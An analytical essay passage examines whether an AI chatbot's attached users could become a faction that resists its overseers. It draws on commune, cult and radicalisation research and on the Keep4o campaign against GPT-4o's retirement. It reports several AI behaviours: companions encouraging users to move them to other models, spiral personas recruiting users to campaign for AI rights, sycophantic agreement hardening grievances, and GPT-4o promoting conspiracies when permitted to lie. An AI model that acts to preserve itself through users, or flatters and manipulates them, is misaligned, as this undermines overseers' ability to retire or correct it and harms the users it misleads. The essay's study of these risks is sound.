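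The idle members leave, and the average rises to five hours. Membership is then worth $100 to each remaining member, or $70 after the cost of the rule, so they are better off than before. An idle member who was tempted to return would get $25 of value for $30 of trouble. (The figures are invented, and a rule that cost $110 would drive everyone out.)

The campaign still gets 200 hours of work, now from 40 people, but it has lost 60 possible signatures. Strictness therefore suits a group that needs sustained effort more than a large membership. An online campaign to save a chatbot will usually want as many names as it can get, so it has a good reason not to be strict.

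In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested whether communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer. They gathered records on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, and counted the demands each made, such as rules about food, drink, dress, possessions and contact with outsiders. Religious communes that made more demands lasted longer, but the number of demands made no detectable difference in secular communes.

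This is awkward for the simplest version of Iannaccone's argument, because a demanding rule should screen out half-hearted socialists as well as half-hearted believers. One explanation, which draws on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, is that sacrifice binds people only when they regard the demand as sacred. A member of a secular commune who gives up meat to save money can calculate the savings and may decide that the rule is silly, whereas a believer who gives it up for God can't easily check whether the sacrifice was worthwhile. The secular communes also tended to be short-lived and to demand less, so there was less variation among them and an effect would have been harder to detect.

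Groups of chatbot users could fall on either side of this divide. Lee and colleagues describe a forum split between users who think a companion is only a machine that reflects what the user puts in and users who suspect there is something more. If the pattern from the communes carries over, sacrifice would strengthen the second camp much more than the first. Whether it does is very uncertain, because forum members don't live or work together as commune members did.

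### Feeling at one with a group

Some people stay loyal even when it requires extreme sacrifice, and psychologists have tried to identify them in advance. In *Identity Fusion* (2009), William Swann, Ángel Gómez and colleagues introduced a measure of identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group in which the person keeps a strong sense of self but experiences the group's fate as personal. In the simplest version of the test, people choose from five pictures of a small circle representing themselves and a large one representing the group. The pictures range from fully apart to fully overlapping, and people who choose the one with the small circle wholly inside the large one count as fused.

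The measure is better than ordinary questions about group identity at predicting what people say they would do for the group. In experiments that Swann and colleagues published in 2010, Spaniards who were fused with Spain were more likely than others to say they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save fellow Spaniards. That scenario was hypothetical, but *Brothers in Arms* (2014), by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, studied 179 members of Libyan revolutionary battalions who had taken real risks. Asked to choose the one group they were most fused with, 45% of front-line fighters picked their battalion over their own family, compared with 28% of those in support roles. Fighting may have created the bond, or men who already felt it may have volunteered for the front.

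Shared suffering seems to be one source of fusion. Martha Newson and colleagues found in *United in Defeat* (2021) that supporters of England's least successful top-flight football clubs were more strongly bonded to one another than supporters of the most successful. Users who go through the loss of a chatbot together might also grow closer.

People can also fuse with an individual, and researchers have used the fusion measure to study supporters of Donald Trump. A user who says she doesn't know who she is without her chatbot sounds fused with it, but she may feel no particular attachment to its other users. Researchers could ask users to rate their fusion with the AI and with its other users separately, then record who was still campaigning six months later. No published study appears to have done this.

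### How long members stay

Even groups that make heavy use of these mechanisms lose most of their members. The psychiatrist Saul Levine studied hundreds of young people who had joined intense religious and political groups, and reported in *Radical Departures* (1984) that more than nine in ten returned home within two years. Barker likewise found that most people who joined the Unification Church soon left of their own accord.

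For *Leaving Cults* (1987), Stuart Wright asked 45 people who had left three such movements how they felt about the experience. Two-thirds said they were wiser for it, and only 9% said they had been duped or brainwashed. Close relationships that the movement didn't control had helped loosen their ties, as had a growing sense that it was failing to change the world.

The consequences for oversight depend on how long a dispute lasts. If nine in ten members leave within two years, and the same share of the remaining members leaves each month, then about 96% remain after two weeks, 56% after six months and 10% after two years. People often leave fastest at the beginning, so the two-week and six-month figures may be too high. Still, such a group could keep almost all its members through a 15-day notice period like the one OpenAI gave in January 2026. To fight a bill for two years, it would have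 to replace most of them.

People who doubt that failure drives members away usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The researchers had observers join a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue believers. According to the book, when neither came, the most committed members kept their faith and began eagerly seeking converts, which eased the conflict between what they believed and what had happened. If groups generally behaved like this, a campaign that lost its chatbot might grow stronger.

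Thomas Kelly challenged the story in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly available archival papers. He found that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date. He also found that after the date passed, most members quickly gave up the belief, and the group stopped recruiting and broke up. The researchers had also interfered heavily. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped bring about the book's climactic events.

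Kelly's evidence removes the most famous example of a group that grew more zealous after its prediction failed, but it doesn't show that this never happens. Martin herself kept delivering messages from higher beings for decades, under the name Sister Thedra. Followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When that didn't happen, most of them drifted away, but a minority reinterpreted the date and helped found the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

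Some believers keep believing after a prediction fails, but a campaign can't count on it. Some users who believed they had awakened a spiral persona gave up on it when it lied to them too blatantly. A chatbot that assured its supporters it would soon return would similarly risk losing some of them if it didn't.

### From a private bond to a group

A chatbot has some advantages over any sect. Unlike a human leader with 100,000 followers, it can give each person its full attention at any hour, no matter how often they want to talk about their problems. But attachment isn't enough to create a loyal group, or a popular chatbot would already have one.

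But attention of this kind ties each user to the chatbot rather than to other users. Nineteenth-century communes saw exclusive bonds as a threat. The Shakers required celibacy and separated husbands from wives, and the Oneida Community in New York discouraged couples from becoming too attached to each other, because people who lived for one partner had less to give the group. Wright found that private relationships also drew people out of modern movements. A woman who spends her evenings with a chatbot is in much the same position as someone in an Oneida couple. Her bond with it could move her to join a campaign, but it also takes up time she could give to the campaign.

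Shared loss is the most plausible way for such separate bonds to become a common one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the mood in the forum that Lee and colleagues studied, which had been improving, began to worsen, though the change was small. Model changes and ways of coping with them made up a third of the discussions in their sample. Replika users had also grieved together in 2023, after the company removed erotic role-play. Such an event gives people who had shared only a hobby the same complaint against the same company on the same day.

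The forum also gave members practical help and acceptance that they could not get from the chatbot. They swapped phrases to bring back a companion's old manner, instructions for avoiding its new restrictions, and advice on keeping records. Several interviewees said it was a relief to talk to people who did not judge them. These benefits of membership resemble a weak form of communion.

Ridicule might even have some of the same effect as a strict rule. Someone who admits to having an AI partner risks mockery from strangers and trouble at home, so those who do are probably more serious than average. Iannaccone's theory predicts that such stigma would make a group smaller and more devoted. But many users avoid ridicule by keeping quiet. One interviewee told her children that she used AI for business, and others preferred private or invitation-only forums. Hidden members can still find comfort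 in the group, but they are less able to help when it needs someone to speak to a reporter.

Chatbot users sacrifice and invest little. Posting in a forum is free, and a subscription buys many things besides the favourite model. The largest investment many users make is their record of the relationship, which may hold months of conversations, milestones and instructions about how the companion should behave. Investments kept people in Kanter's communes because members couldn't take them when they left, but a chatbot user can copy her records into a rival's chatbot in an afternoon.

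Many interviewees moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer, and many said that the companion had encouraged the move. One reported that hers still said the same things on Grok, though perhaps a little less poetically. Others doubted that the copy was the same companion. Users who were satisfied with the copy had stayed loyal to the companion while abandoning the model, and had much less reason to fight the model's retirement.

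Being able to switch to another company's chatbot weakens a faction that defends one company's model, but not a faction that opposes rules for the whole industry. If a legislature banned romantic chatbots, users of every company's products would lose their companions at once, and none could solve the problem by switching. People who now have little reason to stay in touch would then share an opponent.

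## How groups turn against outsiders

The fifth premise, that an AI's supporters come to treat its overseers as opponents, is the one the wider claim probably doesn't need. Users who lost their AI companions to a new law would share an opponent, but they could campaign against the legislators without hating them. The premise still matters because people who see a regulator as an enemy are less likely to believe its evidence that a model is dangerous, and a few of them might hurt someone.

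### Favouring one's own side

In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971), Henri Tajfel and colleagues tested how little it takes for people to favour their own group. They told schoolboys in Bristol that their groups were based on how they estimated numbers of dots, or on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In fact, the groups were random, and no boy knew who else was in his. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not give any to himself.

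Most boys gave more points to members of their own group. In some of the choices, giving their own group more points meant reducing its lead over the other group. On one sheet, a boy could award 19 points to someone in his group and 25 to someone in the other, or 7 and 1, or one of several combinations in between. The boys tended to give up some of their own group's points to keep it ahead.

People who want their group to come out ahead don't necessarily want to harm outsiders. In *Categorization Is Not Enough* (1992), Amélie Mummendey and colleagues had people hand out unpleasant noise instead of money, and the favouritism largely disappeared. It tended to return when people's own group was small or had low status, so the finding is less reassuring about chatbot users whom many people ridicule. In *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999), Marilynn Brewer argued that attachment to one's own group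 and hostility toward outsiders have different causes, and that people often feel the attachment without the hostility.

A shared hashtag may therefore be enough to make a chatbot's defenders favour one another, but it probably won't make them hate the company that runs the chatbot.

### The summer camps

In 1954, Muzafer Sherif and colleagues took 22 boys aged about 11 to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, in two groups that at first did not know about each other. The groups named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. When the researchers announced a tournament with prizes only for the winners, the boys traded insults, burned a flag and raided each other's cabins. The hostility subsided after the groups had to work together on several tasks, such as restoring the camp's water supply. Sherif concluded that groups become enemies when they compete for something only one of them can have.

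Gina Perry went through Sherif's papers for *The Lost Boys* (2018) and found that the staff had helped stir up the conflict. She also described an earlier, failed attempt in upstate New York in 1953, where the boys had made friends before the staff split them into groups. The staff secretly damaged the boys' belongings, hoping each group would blame the other, but the boys stayed on good terms and some began to suspect the adults. Sherif abandoned that study, and the following year he kept the groups apart from the start.

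Perry's findings weaken the conclusion about competition, because the staff may have caused some of the hostility that Sherif attributed to the tournament. But they make the camps more relevant to AI. The staff posed as neutral helpers while setting the boys against each other, and a human sponsor could do roughly the same through a chatbot. This worked at Robbers Cave, where the boys had never met the other side, but failed at the other camp, where they had friends on it. Two camps are a tiny sample, but few chatbot users know anyone who works for an AI company, so in this respect they resemble the boys at Robbers Cave.

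### From grievance to hostility

Blake Riek and colleagues pooled earlier studies in *Intergroup Threat and Outgroup Attitudes* (2006) and found that people tend to think worse of another group when they see it as a threat to their interests or values. Most of that evidence is correlational, and disliking a group can also make people see it as a threat. Still, when a company retires an AI model as a matter of routine, someone who relies on the model every night may see that as an attack.

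People's views become more extreme when they are cut off from disagreement. David Myers and George Bishop (1970) had high-school students discuss racial issues in groups of like-minded people. The more prejudiced groups became more prejudiced, and the less prejudiced ones became less so. In such a group, people mostly hear new reasons for what they already think. A private forum for users who have all lost the same AI companion could have a similar effect.

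Jeremy Ginges and Scott Atran surveyed Palestinians for *Humiliation and the Inertia Effect* (2008) and found that those who felt more humiliated by the Israeli occupation were less likely to support suicide attacks. Those who felt humiliated by a peace deal were also less likely to support it. If this applies to milder conflicts, humiliated AI users might be more likely to refuse a compromise than to attack anyone.

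Harsh treatment by the authorities can turn a protest movement toward violence. On 2 June 1967, a police officer in West Berlin shot dead Benno Ohnesorg, a student at a demonstration against the Shah of Iran. His death radicalised part of the student movement, and a militant group later named itself after the date. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko use the term "jujitsu politics" for the tactic of provoking a government into an overreaction that brings the group new sympathisers. Repression can also frighten people into giving up. Christian Davenport's review *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) describes studies that found repression increased dissent, reduced it or made no difference. A company that banned the organisers of a campaign from its forum could not be sure which effect the ban would have.

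### Radical opinions and radical actions

In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), McCauley and Moskalenko separate what people think from what they do, and picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid rises from people at the base who don't care about the cause, to those who sympathise with it, to those who think it justifies violence, and to those at the top who feel a personal duty to use violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing for the cause, to legal activists, to people who break the law, and to those who attack civilians.

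People don't have to move up either pyramid one level at a time. Someone may join a violent group because a friend is in it, or for excitement, without having thought much about the cause. Someone else may believe all her life that violence is justified and never commit any. McCauley and Moskalenko point to polls taken after the London bombings of 2005, which implied that about 50,000 British Muslims thought further attacks would be justified. The police arrested only hundreds of people for terrorism offences, or around 1% of that number. Acting on such a belief is harder than telling a pollster about it, because it takes skill, opportunity and a willingness to go to prison.

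Angry posts about a company are therefore a poor guide to who will do anything. However, a popular chatbot has many users, and violence does not need many people. Suppose that 1% of GPT-4o's roughly 100,000 daily users in early 2026 had come to think violence against OpenAI was justified, and that 1% of them acted. That would be 10 people. (The first figure is invented, and the second comes from a very different conflict.)

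### What a chatbot adds

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot flatters people in private, where nobody else can object. When an employee flatters his boss in a meeting, a colleague can show disapproval. Du and colleagues also note that a chatbot mostly waits for the user to express an opinion before agreeing with it, whereas a skilled human flatterer creates openings for praise. Their argument is theoretical, but it suggests that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot is more likely to strengthen a grievance than to start one.

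In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how such agreement affects people in a quarrel. They recruited 2,405 Americans for three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed participants' answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one.

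| Experiment | People | Feels in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. After the live conversation, people rated their trust in the sycophantic version just under half a point higher and their willingness to use it again 0.61 points higher. Some described it as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

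This may be because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's side. In a dispute over a model's retirement, such replies would leave out the developer's side. A user might come away, without hating anyone, more convinced that the company had wronged her and less interested in an offer such as longer notice.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than flattery making them less contrite. Participants also answered soon after a single exchange about a conflict with another person. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with a dispute between a user and an AI company.

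A user who believes that people are plotting against him is a harder case. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by sending each the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day. The messages came from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He first asked about online privacy, then came to suspect that someone was targeting him. From day 11 he wondered whether his friends, then his coworkers and then his family were repeating ideas that algorithms had fed them. A model that agreed would have helped discredit the people most likely to tell him he was wrong.

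Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat his messages as a possible sign of illness. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on day 6 and GPT-4o on day 22. Two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14, but never advised him to take a break from the chatbot, which by then had become part of his delusion. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never treated his messages as a possible sign of illness, and they offered more emotional support as he got worse.

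Quick recognition was not always good either. Sterna and colleagues thought that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the man away before helping him test his suspicions. Each model had only one conversation, so chance may explain some of the differences between models, and the script did not react to their answers. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* reports that police arrested the ex-partner in January 2026 and that he faced four counts of bomb threats and one of assault with a deadly weapon. He was unfit to stand trial and went to a psychiatric facility. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fueled his delusions. Even if she is right, his hostility was not toward the AI's overseers. He repeatedly wrote to OpenAI's security and moderation team to ask for urgent help.

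### Chatbots can also reduce hostile beliefs

Conspiracy theories give people an enemy, and chatbots have been unusually good at talking people out of them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by an average of about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

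*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) used two experiments with 2,193 Americans to test why conversations with an AI change people's minds, varying one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI remained effective when the researchers told people that it was trying to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Only forbidding it to use facts and arguments substantially weakened the effect. A chatbot may therefore be able to correct a hostile belief even if the user doesn't first come to see it as a friend.

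Arguing with an AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories even while events are still unfolding. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited 472 believers in conspiracy theories after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Arguing with the AI lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points out of 100, compared with chatting to it about something else. In the Kirk experiment, these arguments made no difference to support for political violence. That support was already close to the bottom of the scale, even though everyone in the study believed in some conspiracy, which fits McCauley and Moskalenko's warning against treating extreme beliefs as a sign of coming violence.

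The same method works in the other direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. When its instructions allowed it to lie, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour and ended the conversation 99% confident, writing that "we need to stand up to people in power". A second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims, lowered the participant's confidence to 10%.

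Participants found the AI more collaborative when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one. But when Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a theory and still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against one. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

These results are encouraging if a campaign's anger is based on a false story, such as the claim that a company is retiring a model to hide proof that the model is conscious. They are less useful if the grievance is real. A chatbot can't debunk a user's grief, and if the company broke a promise to her, an accurate account of events would support her complaint.

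### The reported threats to OpenAI staff

Reports from November 2025 may show this kind of hostility. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025) states that OpenAI employees were receiving threatening messages from users angry about losing the model, and that many of the complaints appeared to be AI-generated. It also suggests that more persuasive AI systems could one day run such campaigns themselves.

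The report summarizes a talk-show transcript and attributes the claim to Rune Kvist, whom it describes as an employee of a different company, AIUC. It quotes no message, and no police record, statement from OpenAI or published threat seems to have come to light. The report also describes GPT-4o as being retired at the time, more than two months before OpenAI announced the final withdrawal.

The name "Rune" may be a transcription error for "Roon", the name under which a well-known OpenAI researcher posts. Four days before the digest appeared, he publicly wished for GPT-4o's demise. If the talk show was discussing messages he had received, the claim would come from someone with first-hand knowledge, and the messages would be replies to a provocation. This is a guess, but anyone with the recording could check it.

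It is well established that many users were upset and said so in public. In *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts about the model's replacement and traced the resistance to users' dependence on the model for work and their emotional attachment to it. Some people very plausibly sent abusive messages to staff, since this happens in most online disputes. But the evidence for threats is a second-hand summary, and nobody has shown how many there were, who sent them or whether the senders coordinated.

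People are often wrong about whether a text comes from an AI. Even if an AI did write the messages, that would prove little, because an angry user may have asked a chatbot to write one for her. Only the chat histories could show whether GPT-4o had encouraged threats.

Violence against OpenAI is much better documented. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* cites a criminal complaint alleging that a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. The article also discusses shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre. The note left there read "no data centers", which expresses hostility toward AI projects, not a wish to protect an AI.

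### Mocking the users

In a press release, the #keep4o campaign accuses OpenAI staff of systematically mocking and dehumanising people who relied on GPT-4o, and it quotes the researcher's remark as evidence. The accusation is one-sided, but the remark clearly allowed organisers to say that OpenAI's employees despised them, as well as complain that the company had changed a product.

Ridicule could produce several of the conditions that make groups hostile. It lowers the group's status and drives members into private forums, where they hear less disagreement. Users who feel humiliated may also reject a reasonable compromise. The chatbot remains patient and polite, so its contrast with the people who want to retire it grows each time one of them mocks its users.

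Overseers can easily avoid jokes about users, but they have to say publicly when a model is dangerous, and a user who feels fused with her chatbot may take any criticism of it as an insult to herself. If they soften the warning to spare her feelings, other users may not realise that they are at risk. If they say nothing, she may hear explanations for the model's retirement only from the chatbot and from other people who want it back.

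## The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The Keep4o campaign, in which users fought OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, is the closest real case to the six premises. Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of the campaign's public posts. Nobody seems to have published a comparable sample of the defenders' private conversations with GPT-4o, so what it told them is mostly unknown.

### Two removals

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o the same day, without notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users then filled a Reddit question session held by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with pleas to bring the model back, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

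Paying subscribers got the model back in less than 24 hours, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, or within 48 hours, according to the campaign. Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep it, and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

In late September, subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some replies to emotional messages seemed to come from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system could switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 during a sensitive conversation. OpenAI had announced such switching on 2 September, but campaigners accused the company of secretly replacing a model they were paying for. A petition against the practice, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, gathered at least 513 signatures.

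In November, OpenAI told developers that it would remove one version of GPT-4o from its API in February 2026. A spokesperson stressed that this applied only to the API, and the company had set no date for removing the model from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. On 29 January, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

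Posts under the campaign's hashtag peaked around the withdrawal. On a live podcast on 6 February, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on schedule, and four days later it also removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT. Older versions stayed in the API, where some users were trying to rebuild the companion they had lost.

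### What the campaign has done since

On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with signs and several hundred paper cranes. In May, the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a proposal for a "legacy tier". Subscribers would pay extra for an unchanging GPT-4o with a daily usage limit, and OpenAI would have no further training costs. The group asked for a written answer within three weeks.

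In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version under a permissive licence, or at least to promise not to delete them. On 7 October, a long-standing supporter suggested that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models but keep its training data and methods private. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded by 11 October.

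Campaigners have also turned to public bodies. In February they called on the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate banking committee to investigate OpenAI. Two researchers surveyed users and prepared the results for the justice departments of California and Delaware, whose attorneys general supervise OpenAI's non-profit parent. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, asks supporters to file complaints under disability law with the US Justice Department. No investigation seems to have followed.

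The survey is weak evidence about GPT-4o's users in general. Its 645 respondents answered during a fight over the model's future, and the comparison of GPT-4o's benefits with those of antidepressants relies on their own accounts of how their lives had changed. The survey does show that some disabled people considered the model an aid they could not easily replace. A petition signer with a spinal cord injury, quoted on the Change.org page *4o*, said a GPT-4o persona called Cleo got her writing again.

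量子位 observed that the campaign's requests had shrunk over time, from returning the model to not deleting it. But publishing the weights would weaken oversight much more than restoring the model to ChatGPT, because nobody could recall the copies. The coalition argued that publication was safe because OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had rated it low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, although the same report rated it medium-risk for persuasion.

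OpenAI is due to remove the remaining text versions of GPT-4o from its API on 14 January 2027. It gave developers three months' notice, although its published policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. A thread on its developer forum objecting to the short notice had no replies by mid-November.

### What campaigners wrote

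Lai studied 1,482 English posts on X from the campaign's first nine days. Two researchers read every post. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, and about 27% described attachment. Only 6% described both. Most posts described neither, and nearly three-fifths fitted none of the study's categories. The posts came from 381 accounts, so a few prolific people could have had a large effect on these percentages.

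Many of the attached users thought their companion could not exist on another model. One wrote that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". Lai argues that such users had little choice but to protest, because they could not have taken the companion with them to a competitor. In the forum that Lee and colleagues studied, however, many people did move their companions. The two groups may have disagreed about what a companion is, but people who had moved successfully also had less reason to post under a protest hashtag.

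Lai's best-known result is that 52% of posts that used coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", also made claims about rights or consent, compared with 15% of posts with weaker or no language about lost choice. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. Lai concludes that taking away the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about rights.

This is plausible, but the 52% is 16 posts out of only 31. Someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on her is close to making a claim about rights, so the two kinds of language might go together whatever caused the protest. Every post carried the campaign's hashtag, so the study cannot show why some users joined and others didn't. The campaign later cited the study as proof that the uprising was "mathematically predictable", which goes far beyond the evidence.

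Wu covered a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% the style and quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could be counted under two of these reasons.

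Nearly half of the classifiable posts made a demand. The table shows the most common ones.

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop changing how the model behaves, including by switching models | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising users | 13% |
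| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| Handle replacements more fairly | 12% |
| Preserve the model or allow independent use | 4% |

Demands for accountability appeared in more posts than demands for the model's return. A company could therefore meet some of the campaign's demands without keeping the model running, for example by explaining its decisions and giving longer notice.

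Wu searched for a single hashtag, which excludes users who complained elsewhere or accepted the change. The classification is also provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the campaign was defending, sorted the posts. Only the coding of reasons has been checked for reliability, against one human reader on 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good. In May, the #Keep4o Community cited what appears to be an earlier analysis of the same 61,846 posts, in which 4,951 gave the relationship as a reason. Wu counted 8,403, though the share is about the same in both. The counts evidently depend a good deal on the coding rules, so the shares are a safer guide.

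### Counting the supporters

The main petition began in April 2025, months before the first removal. It had about 21,900 signatures in mid-February 2026 and 23,930 on 11 October. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that this was 100,000 people, which assumes that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Using Adele Lopez's figure of 190 million daily users, it would be 190,000 people.

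The signatures collected by mid-February would equal 22% of the lower estimate and about 12% of the higher one. These percentages don't show that GPT-4o's users were exceptionally well organised, because the signatures had built up over ten months and anyone could sign, whether or not they used GPT-4o every day.

Campaigners dispute OpenAI's 0.1% figure. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition for publishing the model's weights, objects that free users could not select the model and that ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5. Both objections have some merit. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of daily users paid for ChatGPT and that the switching discouraged half of the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o. The people who chose GPT-4o would then be 2% of subscribers, and the true demand would be 4%. That is 40 times OpenAI's figure, but still a small minority of subscribers.

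Participation falls steeply as the effort required rises or the demand becomes more specialised.

| Activity | People |
|---|---|
| Signed the main petition, by October 2026 | 23,930 |
| Posted under the hashtag, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 accounts |
| Answered the accessibility survey | 645 |
| Signed *Save GPT-4o*, by October 2026 | 472 |
| Attended the vigil in San Francisco | about 30 |

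These groups overlap to an unknown extent, and most supporters lived too far away to attend the vigil. Even so, the pattern resembles the drop-off Barker recorded between a first visit to the Unification Church and full-time membership.

### OpenAI's reasons and the campaign's complaints

OpenAI gave only product reasons for the retirement. It cited GPT-4o's low use and the improvements in newer models, and said that dropping old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It retired GPT-4.1, two smaller models and the original GPT-5 at the same time.

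OpenAI had raised safety concerns about GPT-4o earlier, but to justify other decisions. In August 2025, it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. It also described the switching of sensitive conversations as a safety measure. In the February podcast, Altman said relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more", but he did not directly mention the retirement.

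The campaign's strongest complaint is that users got too little notice. OpenAI had promised plenty, but it gave ChatGPT subscribers 15 days, while developers had almost three months before losing one API version. The company now tells developers to expect about 15 days' notice for experimental preview models, which it advises them not to rely on.

The other alleged broken promise is less clear. According to the campaign, Altman said in late October 2025 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", which could have been true then even if the company had made such plans by January. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) calls the assurance a deliberate trick to keep subscribers paying through the holidays. Campaigners also found it suspicious that the retirement fell on Senator Elizabeth Warren's deadline for OpenAI to answer questions about its finances. They offered no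 evidence for either accusation beyond the timing.

Some staff made matters worse. Roon, the researcher who had hoped the model would "die soon", later apologised for the wording but stood by his view that the model was unsafe. The day after the retirement notice, another employee posted an invitation to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach. The employee has since deleted it, but the campaign kept a copy. In February, when someone warned Roon against provoking the campaigners, he replied that he loved "kicking the hornets nest".

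### Did GPT-4o recruit anyone?

As with the spiral personas, only dated chat histories could show whether GPT-4o suggested a protest before its users had thought of one. Neither Lai nor Wu had access to users' chats, and it's rarely possible to tell from a public post what led to it. Some spiral personas did get users to campaign for AI rights, so it would be surprising if GPT-4o had never encouraged anyone to defend it. But nobody has shown that such encouragement brought in many of the campaign's members.

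People had enough reason to protest without a chatbot's encouragement, because OpenAI had removed, without advance notice, something they used every day. Users also protest when a company retires products that cannot persuade them to. On OpenAI's developer forum, people have asked the company to keep two text-to-speech models because "familiar voices matter", and have warned that losing an image generator could ruin the look of a game. Those threads are tiny compared with Keep4o, so the way GPT-4o talked with users probably explains much of the campaign's size and intensity.

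According to the #keep4o movement, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's hidden instructions after the January announcement, telling it to present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". If this is accurate, the company was using GPT-4o to calm the people defending it. This apparently didn't work on those who were already organising, who cited the instruction as another betrayal.

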